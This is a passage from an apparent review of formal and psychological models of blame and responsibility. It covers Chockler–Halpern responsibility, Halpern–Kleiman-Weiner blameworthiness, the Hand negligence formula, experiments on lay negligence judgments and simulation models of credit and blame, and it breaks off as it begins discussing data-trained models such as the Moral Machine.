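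This simple test fails when there are two sufficient causes. Suppose two tenants each leave a tap running, and either tap would have flooded the flat below. Turning off one tap makes no difference, so the test implies that neither tenant caused the flood. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, use a definition of causation that allows other facts to change first. If the second tap had been off, the flood would have depended on the first, so both tenants are causes. Chockler and Halpern then define how responsible each cause is:

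degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on this person. For each tenant, k is 1, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each voter on the winning side has a responsibility of 1.

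The degree of responsibility depends on the actual facts, whether or not the agent knew them. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility. To calculate it, one lists the situations the agent considers possible before acting, multiplies the agent's responsibility in each by the probability of that situation, and adds the results. Suppose a firing squad has ten marksmen, one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows who has it. The man with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. If Cynthia thinks there is a 5% chance that children are in the pile, her degree of blame for hitting a child is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05.

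The result can depend on which variables the modeller includes. In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. Her responsibility is 1/2 in a model that records only who threw, but 1 in a model that also records whose rock hit. The definition also excludes, by design, the agent's intentions and the merits of the alternatives, so Cynthia gets the same blame whether driving around the leaves was easy or would have killed her.

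### Blame as avoidable risk

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, take alternatives and their costs into account. They first measure how much riskier an act was than an alternative:

δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′))

They then reduce this figure if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blameworthiness of a relative to a′ = δ(a, a′, φ) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) ÷ N

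The agent's degree of blameworthiness is the largest value this gives for any available alternative. The symbols have these meanings:

- **a** is what the agent did, and **a′** is something else the agent could have done.
- **φ** (phi) is the outcome in question, such as a child's death.
- **Pr** is the probability of the outcome, judged before the act.
- **δ** (delta) is the extra risk from doing a instead of a′. It is 0 if a was no riskier.
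- **c** is the expected cost of an act, which can include effort, time, danger and emotional strain.
- **N** determines how much costs count as an excuse. It must be larger than the cost of any available act, and the larger it is, the less costs matter.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include costs because of cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom by giving up his own life but did nothing. Bob's choice raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but people don't usually blame someone for not sacrificing their own life.

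The numbers in this example are invented. In Cynthia's case, suppose driving around the leaves costs 1 more than driving through them, because it disappoints her brother, and N is 10. The cost factor is then (10 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.9. Suppose also that Cynthia thinks driving around would lower the risk of hitting a child by 0.05, a reasonable person in her position would estimate 0.30, and people who know that the children died would estimate 0.60 in hindsight.

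| Whose probabilities | Risk avoided (δ) | Cost factor | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynthia's own | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| A reasonable person's | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| An observer's in hindsight | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.54 |

The definition accounts for due care through the alternatives and their costs. Suppose Cynthia could also have stopped to search the pile, which is as safe as driving around it but costs 3 more than driving through. Using the reasonable person's probabilities, her blameworthiness relative to searching is 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.21. Her overall blameworthiness stays at 0.27 because the definition uses the alternative that gives the highest figure. If another car swerves at her, driving around the pile costs 9 more than driving through because she might crash. The figure for driving around then falls to 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03, which is her overall blameworthiness if she also cannot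 stop.

The choice of N is harder to justify. Using the reasonable person's probabilities, the degree of blame in the original case is 0.15 with N = 2 and 0.297 with N = 100. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the reduction "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation. A researcher who chose a new N for every story could fit many patterns of ratings, so they would have to fix N in advance to test the formula seriously.

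### Whose probabilities?

Cynthia does the same thing in every row of the table, but her blameworthiness is six times higher when calculated with a reasonable person's probabilities than with her own. The definition has no separate term for negligence, which appears only as this gap between what she believed and what she should have believed.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give two examples in which the formula should not use the agent's own probabilities. In one, a man drinks several beers, sincerely thinks an accident is unlikely, drives, and runs over a pedestrian. In the other, a doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warning about it, and the drug kills a patient with a heart condition. They would judge the doctor by the probabilities he would have had if he had read the literature. The formula works with any set of probabilities, so whoever applies it has to decide what the agent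 should have known.

Calculating the figure twice, once with Cynthia's own probabilities and once with a reasonable person's, separates the legal grades of fault. If she is reckless and knows the risk is 0.30, both figures are 0.27. If she is negligent, the figure is 0.045 by her own probabilities and 0.27 by a reasonable person's. If nobody could have known about the children, both figures are 0.045. In the leaf-pile experiments, people judged recklessness and negligence similarly, as they would if they used mainly the reasonable person's probabilities.

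Simply replacing the doctor's probabilities ignores how hard the warning was to find. The formula gives him the same blame whether it was on the packet or in the last of a thousand papers, but people tend to excuse ignorance when information is hard to get. One solution is to treat reading the literature as an earlier act and include the effort it takes in the formula. He then gets little blame for skipping an enormous search and much more for not reading the packet.

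Chockler and Halpern also consider probabilities from after the event, and note that different legal theories have treated all three sets of probabilities as relevant to responsibility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition uses only probabilities from before the act, so it gives Cynthia the same blame whether she hits sticks or children. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare this with Cushman's finding that judgments of wrongness depend mostly on the agent's state of mind, while punishment also depends on what happened.

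An observer who uses hindsight probabilities will blame her twice as much as a reasonable person looking ahead, 0.54 compared with 0.27. This is a simple formal version of the theory that bad outcomes increase blame by making the risk look greater. It cannot explain the part of the outcome effect that remained in the flood experiments after an expert had fixed the risk at 5%, because the formula gives the same blame whenever the probability, the costs and N are the same.

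### The Hand formula

American lawyers have a simpler formula for negligence. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge sank in New York Harbor while nobody was on board to call for help. Judge Learned Hand proposed that the owner's liability depended on whether

B < P × L

Failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of taking the precaution, P is how much more likely the harm is without it, and L is how large the loss would be. The American Law Institute largely adopted this test in 2010, listing the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of precautions as the primary factors.

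Unlike Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the Hand formula includes severity. Suppose the death of a child counts as a loss of 10,000 on a scale where Cynthia's detour counts as a loss of 1. Under the Hand formula, she is then negligent if the risk is above 1 in 10,000. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, her blameworthiness under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is at most 0.001, whether the outcome is a dead child or a scratched bumper, because the definition measures only how much difference she made to the chance of that outcome. However, the Hand formula gives only a yes-or-no answer.

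Lawyers disagree about how much the Hand formula guides actual decisions. The federal judges Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook endorse it, but according to Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'*, neither has managed to use it to decide whether someone was negligent in any case. Atiq (2026), in *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, objects that lawyers rarely justify adding up burdens and losses across different people. On the usual reading, neither preventing a $1 loss to each of 499 people nor preventing a $499 loss to one person justifies spending $500.

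#### Do laypeople follow it?

Jaeger (2025), in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, tested the formula in five experiments with 1,046 American participants. In one case, a farmer chooses a method that could cause a landslide and destroy his neighbour's barn. In another, the owner of a cricket field chooses not to put up a safety net, and a ball injures someone in the park next door. Participants read what the precaution would have cost, how likely the harm was without it and how large the loss would be. They then rated how strongly they agreed that the defendant was negligent, on a scale from 1 to 8.

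Jaeger chose the numbers so that the cheap precaution was always worth taking and the expensive one never was. If people followed only the Hand formula, the cost of the precaution would change their ratings, but the probability and severity would not. The table shows the average ratings.

| Experiment | Precaution: cheap / expensive | Probability: low / high | Severity: low / high |
|---|---|---|---|
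| 1. Landslide | 5.95 / 4.35 | 4.67 / 5.63 | 5.14 / 5.16 (not significant) |
| 2. Cricket, individual owner | 7.00 / 6.17 | 6.35 / 6.82 | 6.21 / 6.96 |
| 3. Cricket, company | not significant | 6.47 / 7.16 | not significant |
| 4. Landslide, new figures | 5.51 / 4.72 | 4.41 / 5.82 | not tested separately |
| 5. Landslide, arithmetic explained | 6.26 / 4.95 | 5.13 / 6.07 | not tested separately |

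The cost of the precaution affected participants' judgments in four of the five experiments, as it would if people partly weigh costs against benefits. But they may simply find it worse to skip a $6 precaution than a $100,000 one, without comparing either figure with the expected loss. Probability affected judgments in all five, even in the last, where the story stated which method cost-benefit analysis favoured. In the first experiment, 44% of participants called the farmer negligent for not spending $100,000 to avoid a 20% chance of losing a $4,000 barn, an expected loss of $800.

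Jaeger connects the effect of probability to a Kantian view of negligence, which holds that imposing a significant risk on someone without their consent is wrong even if avoiding the risk would be expensive. Participants seemed unaware of how much probability influenced them. In the first three experiments, they rated cost, probability and severity as about equally important to their decisions.

All participants in these experiments read that the harm had occurred, so hindsight may have raised all the ratings. This might help explain why, in the second experiment, 69% of them found the owner negligent even when a net would have cost $14,400 and prevented an expected loss of $6.

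Other evidence on cost-benefit reasoning is mixed. In two experiments reported in *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, Jaeger (2021) told 210 participants whether a precaution was worth its cost and what share of people would have taken it. Only the share affected their judgments of negligence. Choshen-Hillel, Guttel and Harel (2022) did not tell participants what others usually do, and found that they were more likely to judge a farmer's pesticide spraying unreasonable when it was expected to cost his neighbours more than it gained him. People may weigh costs mainly when they don't know what others do.

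In the Hand formula, severity means the loss one could have expected beforehand, not the loss that occurred. In *The Effects of Injury Severity on Jury Negligence Decisions* (1999), mock juries considered a car accident in which the driver had been either reasonable or careless and the injuries were either mild or severe. The driver's conduct strongly affected their judgments of liability, and the actual injuries had a smaller effect.

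Liability is also an imperfect measure of blame. In the four studies reported in *Must Torts Be Wrongs?*, Sanders, Kugler and colleagues found that, depending on the situation, a substantial percentage of people hold a person who was not negligent liable for an accident. They may think that whoever caused the damage should pay for it, even if he did nothing wrong. This is another reason to be cautious about Shultz's use of court decisions to test a model of blame.

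#### What these ratings imply for the blame formula

Jaeger did not test Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, but it depends on probability and cost and ignores severity, which roughly matches the factors that mattered to his participants. It does not match the size of the effects. Under the definition, raising the probability from 0.2% to 20% in the first experiment should have multiplied blameworthiness by 100, but the average rating rose by about one point on an eight-point scale. People may respond to ratios between probabilities rather than differences, or treat anything above a certain level as "risky".

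The definition also multiplies extra risk by a cost factor, so an expensive precaution should reduce blame by more points when the risk is high. In the fifth experiment, however, cost made more difference when the risk was low. The average negligence rating was 4.08 when the precaution was expensive and the risk low, and at least 5.82 in the other three versions. Either a high risk or a cheap precaution appears to be enough to make someone seem negligent. This is a reason to test the multiplication directly, but it doesn't refute it, because the other four experiments found no significant interaction and ratings of negligence are not ratings of blame.

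### What the definitions leave out

Besides severity, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition leaves out how the agent came to overlook a risk. If the probabilities and costs are the same, it assigns equal blame to someone who forgets after setting an alarm that fails and someone who made no effort to remember, although people blame the first less. As with the doctor's reading, a modeller could add an earlier choice about whether to set an alarm, but would then have to decide how far back to go.

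The formula also leaves out character. In the experiment with the forgotten birthday cake, participants blamed Randy slightly less if he cared about the cake. The formula can account for this only if his indifference changes the estimated probability that he would forget.

The definition also excludes intention, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define separately. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if she would no longer have a reason to choose the act once that outcome was settled. Cynthia would have driven through the leaves even if doing so could not affect the children, so she did not intend to hit them. A driver who aimed at the pile hoping to hit a child would be as blameworthy as Cynthia under the definition if the probabilities and costs were the same. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not say how to combine intention with blameworthiness. They suggest that others might call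 what they have defined "responsibility", so a fair test against human ratings would have to ask about both blame and responsibility.

Their paper does not include such a test. It cites experiments on trolley problems, in which people find it more permissible to divert a runaway trolley towards one person when doing so saves more people. These results support the idea that people consider expected benefits when they judge a deliberate choice, but they are weak evidence of how people judge carelessness. Chockler and Halpern likewise support their definitions with examples rather than ratings. An example can show that a definition gives a sensible answer in one case, but not that people's blame rises by the amounts the definition predicts.

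### Blame among several agents

Judging people one at a time can leave each of them with almost no blame for harm they caused together. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe 100 fishermen who share a lake. If at least ten of them overfish, all the fish will die. They all overfish, and the fish die. Each fisherman expected at least ten others to overfish, so he thought his own choice would make almost no difference, and his blameworthiness is close to 0.

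Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group. They blame it according to how much the fishermen could have lowered the risk by coordinating, for example by agreeing on fines, and reduce that blame the harder it would have been to coordinate. If the fishermen share no language and could not have coordinated, even the group gets little blame.

They then divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a total among people who contribute to it jointly. Each member's share is the amount they add to the group's blameworthiness when they join it, averaged over every order in which the members could join. Suppose a foreman could have reduced the risk of a crane accident by 0.2 alone, the crane operator could have done nothing alone, and together they could have reduced it by 0.8, all at no cost. The foreman adds 0.2 if he joins first and 0.8 if he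 joins second, so his share is 0.5. The operator adds 0 if he joins first and 0.6 if he joins second, so his share is 0.3.

The Shapley value is the only method of dividing a group's blame that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the group's blame, renaming people makes no difference, and someone who contributes more to every possible group never gets a smaller share. People may not accept the first condition. If Mandel's students had been dividing a fixed amount of blame, they probably would have blamed one driver less when they blamed the other more, but they did not. Friedenberg and Halpern say that their definition captures at best one of the ways people use the word "blame". They planned experiments to test whether people blame a group less when coordination seems difficult.

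## How do models that simulate minds and events predict responsibility judgments?

The formulas that computer scientists have proposed for blame need someone to supply probabilities, costs and alternatives. Psychologists have built models that calculate some of these inputs by simulating how people choose and how events unfold. They have tested these models mainly on games, votes and animations, not on stories like Cynthia's, and most of the simulated people cannot be careless.

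### Simulating a choice

Most of these models contain a generative model, which is a program that produces behaviour and outcomes from causes such as what a person wants, believes and is able to do. It usually assumes that people choose more or less rationally. The utility of an act is its reward minus its cost, and people are more likely to choose acts with higher utility:

P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) ÷ (sum of exp(β × U) over all available acts)

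Here P(a) is the probability of choosing act a, U is utility, and β sets how reliably the person picks the act with the higher utility. If β is 0, the person chooses at random. If β is 1.5 and the two available acts have utilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the person picks the better one 71% of the time.

Running the program forwards predicts what someone will do. With Bayes' rule, an observer can also work backwards from what someone did to the desires or abilities that best explain it, which psychologists call inverse planning. A modeller can also change one thing, for example by removing a person from the scene, and run the program again to see what would have happened.

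The idea of simulating what would have happened otherwise comes from research on physical events. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg explain in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* that people who judge whether one ball caused another to go through a goal seem to imagine the scene without the first ball. The surer they are that the result would have been different, the more strongly they call the first ball a cause. The counterfactual simulation model reproduces these judgments by replaying the scene without that ball many times in a physics program, with some random variation, and counting how often the result changes.

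### Skill, luck and making a difference

In 2018, Gerstenberg, Ullman and colleagues, in *Lucky or clever?*, combined a counterfactual with a dispositional inference, which is what an observer concludes about a person's character or future conduct from an action:

responsibility = α + w₁ × (change in expected reward) + w₂ × pivotality

The change in expected reward is how much the observer raises or lowers their expectation of the person's future performance after seeing what happened. Pivotality is Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, which is 1 if acting differently would have changed the outcome. The constants α, w₁ and w₂ convert the result to the participants' rating scale.

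In one task, participants judged goalkeepers who knew which way a striker usually shot. In another, they judged game-show contestants who bet on where a two-coloured spinner would land. Of the three types of simulated player, average players go by the odds, skilled players can tell what will happen this time, and unskilled players wrongly believe they can. On a scale where an unskilled goalkeeper's expected success is 0 and a skilled one's is 1, an average goalkeeper scores 0.63.

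Suppose a goalkeeper jumps to the side where the striker shoots only 20% of the time, and misses. Before the shot, the chances that he was unskilled, average or skilled were 26%, 43% and 31%. Afterwards, participants put them at 61%, 24% and 15%. His expected success therefore falls from 0.58 to 0.30:

before: 0.26 × 0 + 0.43 × 0.63 + 0.31 × 1 = 0.58

after: 0.61 × 0 + 0.24 × 0.63 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.30

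The model predicted a blame rating of 70 out of 100, and participants gave 77. When a goalkeeper jumped to the side where the striker shot 80% of the time but failed to save the shot, expected success fell by only 0.09. The model predicted a blame rating of 40, and participants gave 32.

Successes are a better test, because the same kind of surprise had opposite effects in the two tasks. In the first experiment, with 83 participants, goalkeepers got more credit for saves on the unlikely side, which suggest skill, but contestants got less credit for winning on the unlikely colour of a spinner, which suggests a bad bet that happened to win.

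In a second experiment, Gerstenberg and colleagues told participants that some contestants could predict the spinner's result. Of the 41 people who judged contestants, 27 tended to see an unlikely win as a sign of skill and gave more credit for it. The other 14 thought the winner was just as likely to be unskilled and gave less credit. This is good evidence that the credit people give is related to what they conclude about the person, although they might also adjust that conclusion to fit the credit they have already given.

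In both of these tasks, a different choice would always have changed the result. A third experiment varied whether it would. Its 41 participants judged gardeners who chose between a fertiliser that works 30% of the time and one that works 70% of the time. The table shows average blame when the flower failed to grow, with the model's predictions in brackets.

| Fertiliser chosen | The other would also have failed | The other would have worked |
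|---|---|---|
| 30% | 36 (40) | 74 (68) |
| 70% | 20 (17) | 33 (39) |

When the gardener's choice made a difference, blame rose by 38 points if the choice was poor but only 13 if it was good. The model predicted increases of 28 and 22, so adding the two components understates how much the effect of each depends on the other. People blamed the gardener heavily only if he chose badly and his choice mattered, much as they would jail Cynthia only if she was careless and the children died.

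Across the 24 situations in the second and third experiments, predicted and actual average ratings correlated at .86 on data held back from the fitting. The correlation was .70 using only the change in expected reward, .63 using only pivotality, and .66 for a rival model based on whether the person chose the option with the best odds. But the change in expected reward comes from participants' ratings of how skilled each person was, so the model partly predicts one rating from another.

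The simulated players differ in skill but not in how careful they are, and Gerstenberg and colleagues acknowledge that moral judgments would need richer types of agent. They also leave open what the observer should compare the person with. In their example, the basketball player Michael Jordan scores 18 points in a game that his team loses, which is excellent for most players but poor for Jordan, who averaged about 30. A similar question arises when a racing driver reacts only as quickly as an average motorist and hits someone. Comparing her with people in general resembles the legal test of what a reasonable person would do, while comparing her with her own record could make her look much worse.

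Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, tested the two components more directly, using political committees that vote on a policy. In one experiment, participants rated how surprising a member's vote was, as a proxy for what it revealed about the member, and how important it was to the result. These ratings accurately predicted how much responsibility participants in a second experiment assigned to the members. In two further experiments, importance mattered more for judgments of responsibility and surprise more for judgments of wrongfulness, which fits Cushman's two-process theory.

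Surprise would be a poor measure of a driver's carelessness. Common lapses are careless even though people expect them, and a driver who got out to search every pile of leaves would be very surprising without having done anything wrong.

### Effort and intention

Effort can also reveal what someone wants. Sosa, Ullman and colleagues, in *Moral Dynamics*, showed participants animations with an agent, a second character and a fireball. The second character cannot see the fireball and burns on contact with it, while the agent can see it and is immune. In their model, someone who works hard to cause harm must want it badly, so observers condemn the agent in proportion to the effort:

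condemnation ∝ inferred reward from the harm ≈ total effort spent on causing it

The program measures effort as the physical force the agent directs at the harm, so running in circles beforehand doesn't count. According to the rival theory, Moral Kinematics, people judge directly from visible features such as distance, speed and contact. Sosa and colleagues repeated an experiment that had supported Moral Kinematics and report that their own model explained the results. They report that it also captured judgments of a wider range of scenes.

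For accidents, this model gets the relation between effort and condemnation backwards. A careless person typically makes too little effort, for example by not slowing down or not looking. Cynthia spent no effort on hitting children, so the model implies no condemnation. Her car struck them with great force, but a modeller must already know that she did not mean to hit them in order to exclude that force from the calculation.

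Davis, Allen and colleagues, in *Inference from social evaluation*, use a version of the same idea that is easier to adapt. Fifty participants saw maps of 48 journeys in which someone collects a coffee for a co-worker on the way to the office, and rated how much praise the person deserved. On one map, the journey takes 23 units of effort and going straight to the office would have taken 13, so the favour took an extra 10. This extra effort predicted average praise much better (a correlation of .92) than total effort did (.68). Taking a precaution also means making an extra effort for someone else's benefit.

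Wu and colleagues replaced effort with an explicit inference about intention. In their animations, a red character tries to reach a star before time runs out, and a blue character can help or hinder by moving a box. The program infers blue's intention from its movements. It then removes blue, runs the scene many times, and records how often red's result changes:

responsibility = α + β₁ × intention + β₂ × counterfactual

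Intention is how certain it is that blue wanted the actual result, and the counterfactual term is how likely it is that the result would have been different without blue. In the first experiment, 200 participants watched 30 scenes. Separate groups of 50 rated blue's intention, whether red would have succeeded without blue, how much effort blue made, and how responsible blue was. The second experiment, with 150 participants and 24 scenes, used cleverer characters, so red could wait for help, and blue could pretend to help and then block the way. The table shows how closely each combination of ratings predicted the average responsibility rating.

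| Inputs | Exp. 1: correlation | Exp. 2: correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and counterfactual | .93 | .92 |
| Intention only | .90 | .83 |
| Counterfactual only | .68 | .86 |
| Effort and counterfactual | .74 | not tested |
| Outcome, steps taken and box moves | .65 | .50 |

Effort was a poor substitute for intention because people can work equally hard to help or to hinder. The model in the last row, which uses only visible features, did worst in both experiments.

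These comparisons use participants' average ratings of intention and of the counterfactual as inputs. The simulation was used in an earlier step to predict those ratings, and its output correlated with them at between .88 and .97. Averages also hide disagreement, since in the second experiment the combined model best described only 14 of the 50 people who rated responsibility. A model that used intention or the counterfactual alone fit the others better.

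The weights also changed between experiments, falling from 0.69 to 0.38 for intention and rising from 0.25 to 0.55 for the counterfactual. This changes the predictions for accidents. Suppose blue clearly meant to help, but red would certainly have reached the star if blue had stayed away. On a scale from 0 to 100, blue's responsibility is about 28 under the first experiment's equation and about 60 under the second's. Neither equation includes whether blue looked where it was pushing the box.

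### What the agent should have known or done

In their third experiment, Wu and colleagues came closer to testing foreseeability by asking about red's responsibility as well as blue's. The same two characters met twice. In some pairs of rounds, blue blocked red the same way both times. In others, blue cleared a path both times, but in the second round red ignored it and failed. Fifty participants saw both rounds and another 50 saw only the second. Those who had seen the first round gave red an average responsibility rating of 72.7 for failing the second time, compared with 44.0 from those who had not.

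To predict these ratings, the program keeps blue the same but gives red the beliefs about blue that a rational observer would have formed after the first round. It then calculates how likely red would have been to succeed. The more those beliefs would have helped, the more responsibility it assigns to red. The program therefore models "should have known better" by working out what red should have believed from the evidence red had seen. Its predictions had a correlation of .79 with the average ratings.

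The design may have exaggerated the effect, because participants who saw the first round had to say what red should do next before they watched the second. This could have led them to judge red by their own advice. Red's failure also harms nobody else, so red is more like a careless victim than a careless driver, and participants rated responsibility rather than blame.

The other model with a standard of conduct comes from Davis and colleagues, who invented a village of three fishermen. Each spends the day either fishing or clearing fallen trees from the road. A fisherman's strength, from 1 to 3, is the number of fish sacks he can fill or trees he can clear. If any tree is left on the road, they cannot sell their fish. They share all earnings and know each other's strength, but cannot talk to each other before choosing. None of them wants to fall short of the best possible result, so when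 they do, the failure resembles an accident in that respect.

blame = β₁ × (1 − p) + β₂ × 1 ÷ (N + 1)

Here p is the probability that a sensible fisherman would have done what this one did. The second term is again pivotality, but for getting the best result. N is the smallest number of other fishermen who would have had to act differently for this one's action to be pivotal.

Suppose three trees block the road, Fisherman A has strength 2, and B and C each have strength 1. They can sell at most one sack, by having A and either B or C clear trees while the third man fishes. Instead, all three go fishing. In a simple version of the model, p is the share of the best plans that include a man's choice. A fishes in none of the best plans, so his p is 0 and the first term counts fully against him. B fishes in half of them, so his p is 0.5. N is 1 for both men, so A deserves more blame than B only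 because it was clearer what he should do.

Davis and colleagues mainly calculated p in a more elaborate way, in which each fisherman considers what the others will probably do, knowing that they are thinking about him too. They first checked this method against 50 people's opinions of what a fisherman should do, then asked 59 others how much blame the fishermen deserved in 60 scenarios. The full model's correlation with average blame was .83, compared with .77 for the first term alone and .73 for the second alone. The full model also best described the judgments of 36 of the 59 individuals.

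According to Davis and colleagues, a poor choice shows either that the fisherman didn't care or that he didn't think things through. The second possibility is close to what Sarin and Cushman mean by negligence, but the formula assigns the same blame in both cases. What a fisherman could have known also never varies, since everyone knows the strengths and the number of trees.

### Slips and habits

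All these simulations assume that an action reflects a choice, even if a noisy one, but many accidents begin with a movement that nobody chose. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) studied how people judge such slips. A man starting a new job learns that his office door will jam if he turns the knob anticlockwise. He does so anyway, and his co-worker is stuck inside all day. Participants read two versions of the story, one in which the doorknobs at his home turn anticlockwise, so the mistake looks like a habit, and one in which they turn clockwise.

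He makes the same mistake after the same warning in both versions, but average blame was 48 out of 100 when the movement matched his habit at home and 69 when it did not. When asked to explain the movement, 32 of 41 people chose "habit" in the first version, and 27 of 41 chose "accident" in the second. Both are accidental harm in the sense used here. In a follow-up, 40 people gave an explanation and then a blame rating. Average blame differed less between the versions (30 compared with 39), but people who called the movement an accident again blamed him more than those who called it a habit.

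Suspicion of malice may explain some of this difference. When the mistake went against his habit, 5 of the 41 people thought he wanted to trap his co-worker, compared with 1 when it matched. One participant wrote that the man who acted against his habit seemed to do it "just for spite". But most people didn't suspect malice, and the follow-up also found a difference between habit and accident explanations. Gershman and colleagues suggest that a slip against one's habits seems easier to prevent because no habit was pushing the person toward it. The Path Model predicts less blame for the habitual slip for the same reason.

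Another experiment varied whether the man hesitated before turning the knob. Participants thought someone with the wrong habit would be much more likely to turn it the right way if he hesitated. But when they read that he had turned it the wrong way, they blamed him equally whether or not he had hesitated. This is odd if people blame someone more for having had time to think. Gershman and colleagues suggest that participants took the mistake as proof that he had acted out of habit, even when he hesitated.

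Gershman and colleagues did not write a formula for blame, but their results show a gap in the other models. A program that assumes rational choice can attribute the jammed door only to a wish to trap the co-worker, a false belief about the knob, or random noise. Most participants attributed it to habit, and this changed how much they blamed the agent. A simulation could include this explanation by letting habit sometimes override an agent's plan, more often when the agent has repeated the movement many times.

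### Working back from blame

If blame depends in a regular way on what happened, then learning who was blamed is evidence about what happened. Davis and colleagues first tested this with 15 short stories and 50 participants. In one story, a footballer falls over and two players step on him. He blames one of them more, and participants say which one stepped on him on purpose. In other stories, participants judged who had made less effort or who had seen a text message asking for help. On average, participants chose the predicted person in 13.2 of the 15 stories.

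The program predicts such answers by listing the situations that could have occurred, calculating how much blame each would produce, and using Bayes' rule to find which best explains the blame actually given. In an invented example, a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that Cynthia was careless, then hears that a neighbour blames her heavily. For simplicity, the ending does not itself change the 30%. The table shows how often neighbours would blame her heavily in each case.

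| Ending | If careless | If careful | Chance she was careless, given heavy blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticks | 40% | 5% | 77% |
| Children killed | 80% | 40% | 46% |

For the sticks, the calculation is

(0.30 × 0.40) ÷ (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.12 ÷ 0.155 ≈ 0.77

Heavy blame is strong evidence that a driver was careless if the drive caused no damage, but much weaker evidence if children died, because many people would then blame even a careful driver. A listener who ignores how the outcome affects blame may wrongly conclude that the driver was careless, and an AI system that learns from people's blame could make the same mistake.

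Fifty participants learned whether each fisherman in the village got low, medium or high blame, and inferred the missing facts. In one pair of scenarios, a man of strength 3 and two men of strength 1 all went fishing. When the two weak men got high blame, participants inferred that one tree had blocked the road, which either of them could have cleared alone. When the strong man got high blame, they inferred that there were three trees, which the weak men could not have cleared without him. Over 36 scenarios, the full blame model predicted these inferences better than either of its components alone.

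People do not always reason accurately from a judgment back to the action that prompted it. When another 50 participants inferred from praise which route someone had taken to fetch the coffee, total effort predicted their answers slightly better than extra effort did, although extra effort had predicted praise better. Some participants may have looked only at which route was longer, because comparing two routes is harder than judging one. Speakers also differ in how readily they praise or blame. Davis and colleagues give the example of a mother who overpraises her child, and a neighbour who dislikes Cynthia would cause the same problem.

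### Adding carelessness to the simulation

A simulation of Cynthia's drive would have to include the choice of whether to look. The logic of the coffee model can be turned around for this. Someone who accepts a cost for another person's benefit must value that benefit at least as much as the cost. Someone who declines a cheap precaution must value the other person's safety less than the precaution costs. Suppose Cynthia would look if

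w × p × L > c

where c is the cost of looking, p is the chance she sees of hitting a child, L is the loss if she does, and w is the weight she gives to other people's losses, with 1 meaning as much as her own. If she does not look, w must be no more than c ÷ (p × L).

Suppose, for illustration, that c is 1 and L is 1,000. If she thinks the chance is 5%, not looking shows that w is at most 0.02, which is damning. If she thinks it is 1 in 100,000, w could be anything up to 100, so not looking reveals almost nothing about her. Foreseeability therefore affects blame through the inference about her disposition, and the formula needs no separate term for it. The inequality is the Hand formula with the weight w added.

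This works for recklessness but not for forgetting. If Cynthia has forgotten that children play in the leaves, then p is close to zero in her own mind, and we can't infer how much she cares from her not looking. But participants judged her about as harshly for forgetting as for knowingly taking the risk. A program that models people as choosing sensibly given their beliefs cannot reproduce this unless it also represents what comes to mind and what should have come to mind. The method that Wu and colleagues used for red could partly solve this, by simulating the drive again with the beliefs a reasonable resident would have. The modeller would then need to know what evidence residents have, such as how often they see children in the leaves.

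The model also needs a different counterfactual. If a modeller removes Cynthia, the children survive in every version of the story, including the one where another car forces her into the leaves. If the modeller replaces her with a careful driver, the children survive in the version where she drove into the leaves for fun, but may still die in the one where she had to swerve. Wu and colleagues mention a "reasonable" person as one possible replacement, and say it is an open question how people select the relevant counterfactual.

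These models also explain little of the outcome effect. The failures in the games are a missed shot, a dead flower or a day's lost earnings, and the models' formulas have no term for how bad the result was. The experimenter also usually tells participants the odds, such as that a striker shoots left 20% of the time or that a fertiliser works 70% of the time. Readers of the leaf-pile story have to estimate the risk themselves, after learning how it ended. To reproduce their judgments, a program would have to simulate the reader as well as the driver, and let the deaths change how dangerous the leaves seem to the reader.

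## How well do systems trained on human data, including language models, predict these judgments?

The formulas and simulations above require a researcher to decide which facts count. A system trained on human data can instead learn from examples which facts affect people's judgments, and by how much. The largest such data sets record choices about car crashes, which reveal little about negligence. Language models can read any story, so researchers can give them the same vignettes as human participants. The models' average ratings are often close to people's, but several experiments suggest that they depend on different facts than people's ratings do.

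### Models fitted to choices about crashes

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail. One group of people or animals will die if the car stays in its lane, and another will die if it swerves. By October 2017 the site had collected over 30 million answers from more than 3 million people.

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, modelled these answers by assuming that people add up the value of the lives on each side. Their model first breaks each character down into abstract features, so that an elderly woman counts as "old" and "female". Each feature has a weight, and the value of a group is the sum of its weights. The chance that someone chooses to swerve is then

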